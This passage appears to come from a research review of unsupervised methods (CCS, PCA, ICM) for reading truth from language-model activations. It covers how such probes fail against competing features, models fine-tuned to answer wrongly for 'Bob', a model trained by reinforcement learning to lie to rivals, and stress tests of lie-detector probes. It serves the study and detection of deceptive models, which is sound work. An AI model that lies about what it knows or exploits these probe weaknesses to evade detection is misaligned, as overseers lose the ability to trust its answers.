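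Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The model may represent some incorrect solutions as closer to true than others. The activations would then still vary along the truth direction after centring, and CCS could find that variation. Correct solutions might vary less along this direction, making it harder for CCS to find. Researchers could check this by measuring how much the scores of a probe trained on labels vary within each group.

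The result did not carry over to Ctrl-Z, a more realistic task made up of sequences of ten computer commands. Some of the sequences download and run a malicious file. The researchers trained on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe. At 99 and 100 percent, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe doesn't use these training sets, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

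That figure is some of the stronger evidence for a shared direction, because a probe trained only on labelled statements like "x is larger than y" ranked safe code above malicious code fairly well. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on a balanced set. The direction therefore seems to be more general in the larger model.

Scores were also low on balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which summarizes the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute these scores to salient features other than truth, such as the length of the text. A method could also gain some accuracy by detecting a weaker model's style, because that model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

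### Questions without an answer

Most benchmarks contain only questions with a right answer, but many questions people want to ask a powerful model have no right answer, or have one the model can't work out. A good method should be uncertain about these. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A method should score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

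They measured relative confidence, which is the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G denotes the mathematics scores and P the politics scores. Var is their variance and μ is their average. Three invented cases show what the measure detects.

| Behaviour of the scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | Gap between averages | Relative confidence |
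|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive on mathematics, neutral on politics | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Equally decisive on both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Mainly separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no method without labels for this task exceeded 60 percent relative confidence. CCS mainly separated the mathematics from the politics, as in the last row. Bootstrapped prompting was accurate on mathematics but nearly as decisive about politics, and it classified all the liberal answers as correct. This second failure seems more likely to matter in practice, since few people would mix school mathematics with political opinions in one dataset, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. But a real dataset could easily contain several kinds of question, and CCS might sort them by kind.

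The liberal answers follow a pattern that a language model can easily predict, so each round of bootstrapping probably strengthened that pattern, although none of the answers is objectively right.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two ideas for overcoming competing features. One, ensembling, combines many directions in the hope that at least some track truth. They took up to 256 directions, either random or the leading PCA directions, and used each to label the training set. If a direction's labels matched the current ensemble's on more than half the examples, they added it with a weight of 1. Otherwise, they added it with its sign reversed.

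This procedure sets the directions' signs without labels, but it can't distinguish truth from other features. If most of the directions partly track a professor's opinion, the combined result will too. Rescaling the scores to keep directions with larger variation from dominating made the results worse on the mathematics problems.

The other idea uses correct labels from an easy task to choose among directions found on the hard one. A competing feature such as the professor should not help to tell whether 52 is larger than 37, so a direction that tracks it should do badly on the easy task. The researchers weighted each direction by how well it separated true from false number comparisons. Under their formula, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

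They also fitted single probes to a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy one. The easy task's number comparisons never mention a professor, so their labels do not penalize a probe for responding to one. A probe that adds the truth direction to the professor's direction can therefore achieve a low loss on both tasks, using the truth direction on the easy task and mainly the professor's direction on the hard one. To prevent this, a researcher would have to include the competing feature in the easy data, which requires knowing what it is.

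Both ideas sometimes helped, but not reliably. The ensembles of PCA directions that resisted political leaning on LIAR still tracked toxicity on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or more demanding consistency rules, so these results don't rule out a better fix.

### How often real data contain a rival

These experiments are good evidence about which feature an unsupervised method finds when two compete. We can't use them to estimate how often ordinary data contain a feature that the method finds instead of truth, because the researchers either added the competing feature or chose datasets known to have one. CCS succeeds on many standard benchmarks, so a stronger competing feature is not always present, but researchers may have kept using those benchmarks because methods worked on them.

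Schouten and Bloem provide rough evidence from nine datasets to which they added no competing feature. For each dataset, they computed the five directions along which the two halves of the contrast pairs differed most in Llama-2-7b, and measured how accurately each direction predicted the right answer. At the answer word, the first direction was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on seven datasets. The exceptions were COPA, where sentiment stood out more than truth, and RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, the first direction was 49 percent accurate and the second was 68 percent accurate.

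At the full stop after the answer, another direction was more accurate than the leading one on five of the nine. CCS still found the truth direction on three of those five, so the count overstates the problem for CCS. It also covers only one layer of one small model, and choosing the best of five directions by accuracy slightly favours the alternatives. Still, the result suggests that stronger competing features occur in unmodified data often enough to matter, particularly on harder tasks.

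A researcher who uses one of these methods where no labels exist would not see such a failure. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method would give confident answers whether it had found a direction that tracks lawbreaking or one that tracks text length, and the researcher could not tell which from good scores on standard benchmarks.

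### What a rival does to transfer

If a competing feature dominates the training data, CCS fits a probe along that feature's direction, and the probe keeps that direction when a researcher applies it to another task. None of these experiments tested such a probe on a new dataset, but the likely outcomes follow from the feature it detects. Suppose a probe has learned to follow only a professor's stated opinion.

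| New dataset | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| No professor, or a professor who is right half the time | About 50% |
| A professor who is right 90% of the time | 90% |
| A professor who is right 10% of the time | 10%, or 90% if the researcher chooses the sign again |

A researcher would notice the failure in the first row, but the other two could look like successful transfer. The second row is the realistic case, because quoted experts are usually right. Averaging over many datasets would not reveal the problem if experts were usually right in all of them.

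The most informative design would vary the competing feature's relation to truth across datasets. A researcher could fit a probe on data where the professor is right half the time, keep its sign fixed, and test it on data where the professor is usually right, usually wrong, or absent. A probe that tracks truth would score about the same in all three tests. This design can only check for competing features that the researcher has already thought of.

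## Tests where truth and the model's answers or assigned viewpoint differ

In one of the experiments with Alice's opinion, Mistral-7B often repeated her wrong answers while CCS probes on its activations found the right ones. A method for reading latent knowledge should reliably find the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Most datasets can't test this because a capable model's answers are mostly correct. Researchers have therefore built models and prompts that produce predictable false answers to questions the model can answer correctly.

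### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he answers according to whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

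On Alice's questions, the true answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe fitted there could learn to track either. On Bob's questions, the two differ. In their main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation that worries safety researchers, in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need the truth on harder ones, where its answers may be false. Mallen and colleagues chose each probe's layer and sign using only Alice's easy questions, which makes the test stricter than the one Burns and colleagues used.

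They scored each probe by how much of the gap between two reference probes it closed. The lower reference, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, has an average AUROC of 0.53. The upper reference, a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions and tested on her hard ones, has 0.87. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed on Bob's hard questions.

| Method | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
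|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75 | – |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54 | 36 |

CCS's 54 percent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the probe trained with labels. So a direction found without labels, except to choose its sign, transferred to harder questions that the model answered wrongly.

CCS and PCA probes also rarely switched to following the model's output. If they separated true from false on Alice's easy questions, they usually did so on Bob's hard ones. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, and some from later layers worked well for Alice but followed Bob's errors. But many of the unsupervised probes did poorly on Alice's easy questions to begin with.

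The right-hand column shows that both methods did much worse when the training data included Bob's questions and the harder ones, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign in this condition. A method that needs no labels should be able to learn from every question, including those nobody can answer, but Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. Bob's questions may have hurt by making his rule a competing feature, and the harder questions may have hurt because truth probably varies less in the activations on them. The experiment added both kinds of question at once, so it can't separate these effects.

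Prompt wording also mattered. The main experiments used one template per dataset. For Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues also tried a mixture of ten or more templates, then put the same mixture in a standard frame ending with "Is the statement factually correct?" The figures are again the percentage of the gap closed after fitting on Alice's easy questions.

| Prompts | Labelled contrast pairs | CCS | PCA |
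|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 87 | 67 | 59 |
| Mixed templates | 83 | −1 | 6 |
| Mixed templates with the added question | 65 | 52 | 64 |

Varying the wording barely affected the supervised probe but eliminated almost all of the unsupervised probes' performance. Asking about factual correctness restored most of it. For PCA fitted on all questions, this also raised the score from 35 to 67 percent, so the harm from mixing in Bob's data is not inevitable. These figures come from only one model.

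Probes can also be useful without giving the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions whose pattern of scores was unusual. With CCS probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the best labelled probes. The detector did much worse on the datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers for Bob, which suggests that it mostly responded to the change in behaviour rather than to the different name.

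Quirky models may be an easier case than a model that has learned to mislead people. Each was fine-tuned on thousands of correct answers for Alice, which could have made truth on that task more prominent in its activations.

### When the training data can't separate two explanations

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the ambiguity in Alice's questions more closely. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

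| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other, so no amount of ally data can show which one the probe tracks. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

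Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. The activations still contained the true bit, since a probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on them. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the truth from the model's answer.

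The failure also depended on the layer. In every case where the ally-trained probe reversed at the last layer, it had ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' finding that probes from middle layers usually track the right answer, while probes from later layers sometimes track the model's output.

The secret bit is an unusually easy truth to represent, because the model can copy it from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and perfect by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. Reinforcement learning never produced a model that lied selectively about a bit it had to work out, so these results come from a model that Jayabahu instructed to lie.

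This study uses only logistic regression probes trained with labels, so it offers no direct evidence about CCS, but the argument applies to CCS too. "This answer is true" and "this is the answer the model should give" both take opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair, so the CCS loss cannot distinguish them on ally trials. Adding rival trials fixes this for a labelled probe because the labels determine which feature it learns. Without labels, CCS would pick out whichever feature varied more, which may be partly why adding Bob's questions hurt it.

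### Frozen and refitted probes

A study comparing two prompts or models can fit one probe and apply it unchanged to both, which Jayabahu calls a frozen probe, or it can refit the probe for each. Only the frozen probe tests whether a direction transfers from one to the other. If refitted probes score differently, the activations may have changed, or the fitting may have produced another direction that suits the training data equally well.

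Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with different instructions for dealing with rivals, comparing a probe refitted on the ally trials for each instruction with a single frozen probe. AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probe and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen one. For one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

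A refitted probe is sometimes a better measure of what a model represents than a frozen one. When Jayabahu applied probes from the task with a stated bit to the task with a calculated bit, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. The calculated bit was readable, but along a direction that the frozen probe didn't capture. This is a negative result for the transfer of a truth direction, and refitting would have concealed it.

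### Playing a character with false beliefs

A prompt can also make a model give false answers by assigning it a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and Aristotle. They used probes trained on labelled data to score false statements that the character would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character made it speak convincingly as the character but raised these scores by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious raised the scores of false statements denying or praising historical atrocities by 0.28.

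Role-play therefore seems to change a model's answers much more than a truth probe's scores, though it does affect both. When the model played Darwin, false statements he would have accepted scored higher than false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

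von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility on eight linear probes from earlier work. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. At first, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's system prompt, since every false answer came with one. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, many of the probes failed.

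They then built three datasets to find out what the probes were tracking. In each, truth pointed one way and a rival feature the other:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable.
- **The character's belief.** The system prompt describes someone who privately believes a falsehood but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer to 7 + 6, "[11]", obeys the instruction, while the right one, "(13)", does not.

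All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests because their training data had let them learn something other than truth. The failures don't mean that the models no longer represented the truth, since a new probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three.

A coherence objective could also find a direction for likelihood or a character's beliefs instead of truth, because a probe for either can give confident, opposite scores to the two halves of a contrast pair.

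### Coherent labels for a group's opinions

Some researchers deliberately use coherence to recover a viewpoint. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to infer the opinions of 13 countries and three American political groups, along with other preferences. Each item names the group, such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'", and ICM labels it true or false. A chat model then receives the labelled items as examples and predicts the same group's answers to other questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

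| Dataset | No examples | ICM labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (countries) | 63.9 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| OpinionQA (political groups) | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 |

ICM matched golden labels on both and did better than the equally accurate but less coherent labels described earlier. When shown the two possible answers to a question separately, models given ICM labels contradicted themselves less often than models given golden labels.

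The results were weaker for smaller models. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest of six models matched golden labels, and most of the others closed about half to two thirds of the gap. With OLMo-3-7B, ICM labels gave worse performance than no examples on three of four datasets. Even the largest model did not improve significantly for Nigeria, Russia or political independents, and it lost accuracy for Brazil.

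Mahbub and colleagues tried to improve the weak cases with a few human labels. For each of three countries, they set the labels for four of the questions on which ICM was least certain to the correct answers, then ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points, to 70 percent, while the coherence score fell, so the original search had found labels that were more coherent but predicted Nigerian opinion less accurately. The size of the gain is uncertain because these runs used a single random seed.

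Coherence was still informative about accuracy after the researchers had supplied some correct answers. They compared their method of choosing the four questions with two others. For Nigeria, the method that produced the highest coherence (142, compared with 108 and 99) also produced by far the highest accuracy.

### Moral judgements and harmful statements

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions, where the golden labels reflect a viewpoint. One of their benchmarks, the Norm Bank, records crowd workers' judgements, and its creators say it describes people's views rather than setting a standard of right and wrong. The labels in the other, ETHICS, come mostly from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A high score therefore means that the model's most coherent answers agree with what such people think.

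ICM did best on everyday moral judgements, where Mistral-7B reached 96 percent accuracy, up from 67 percent without examples. It did next best on judgements about duty and fairness, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from about 58 to 80 percent. Every model had difficulty judging which of two outcomes is more pleasant, as seen earlier with that Llama model. One possible reason for the difference is that everyday norms make many labels predictable from one another, while knowing which outcome is more pleasant in one pair does little to predict the answer for the next.

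ICM also appeared to reduce social bias on a test of 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a statement. ICM's error rate was 4.1 percent, compared with 11.97 percent for the base models and 9.85 percent for chat models. This is weak evidence of better moral reasoning, because labelling every statement "True" would give a perfect score and mutual predictability rewards uniform labels. Many of the statements also say that people already have a right, which may be false in some countries, but the test would count a model as biased for calling them false.

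Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to examine how 16 models represent harmful and safe claims. They paired statements such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with harmful opposites and ended each with "Yes" and "No", so every pair gave four scores. After fitting an ordinary CCS probe, they measured how far its scores for the two statements conflicted. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ are those for the harmful one, then

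contradiction index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

A high value means that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Two of their illustrative cases show what the index leaves out:

| The probe favours | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| The harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Both cases count as coherent. Swapping the safe and harmful statements leaves the index unchanged, because it only reorders the factors in each product. Their other measure, polar consistency, is also unchanged. This is a more serious form of sign ambiguity. Coherence can show that a probe takes a definite side, but identifying that side requires labels.

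In models with at least two billion parameters, CCS separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 percent accuracy in only 28 percent of layers. In smaller models, it did so in 1.6 percent. Where it worked, the probe seemed to respond to meaning. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt", both consistency measures changed substantially, which would be surprising if the probe had only detected an extra word. But harmful statements also differ from safe ones in tone and social acceptability, so this result doesn't show that the probe tracked truth.

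### What selects the viewpoint

ICM's labels were about 89 percent accurate for Democrats and 90 percent accurate for Republicans. The two sets of labels don't contradict each other because each claim names the group, and most Democrats can say one thing while most Republicans say another. Without the names, the two sets would disagree wherever the parties do, yet each would be coherent enough to predict new answers well. The search found both sets with the same objective, so the group names in the prompts, rather than the objective, determined which set it found.

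This supports using coherent labels once the prompt or data has specified the right question. It also means that good performance on new questions can't show that the labels describe the world rather than someone's opinion of it, even when they are as useful as golden labels.

A researcher can steer a probe toward truth by asking about it in the prompt, as Mallen and colleagues did with their question about factual correctness. That helped their unsupervised probes, but on the PolitiFact statements most methods tracked political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. The other option is to choose data on which truth is the most prominent feature, such as Alice's easy questions. This requires knowing in advance where the model is reliable.

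ICM may depend on this choice more than CCS does. CCS uses activations, which can still encode the right answer when the model outputs a different one. ICM uses the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False". A quirky model has learned to give Bob's wrong answers, which follow a simple rule and so should be easy to predict from one another. On Bob's questions, the most coherent labels would therefore probably be Bob's answers.
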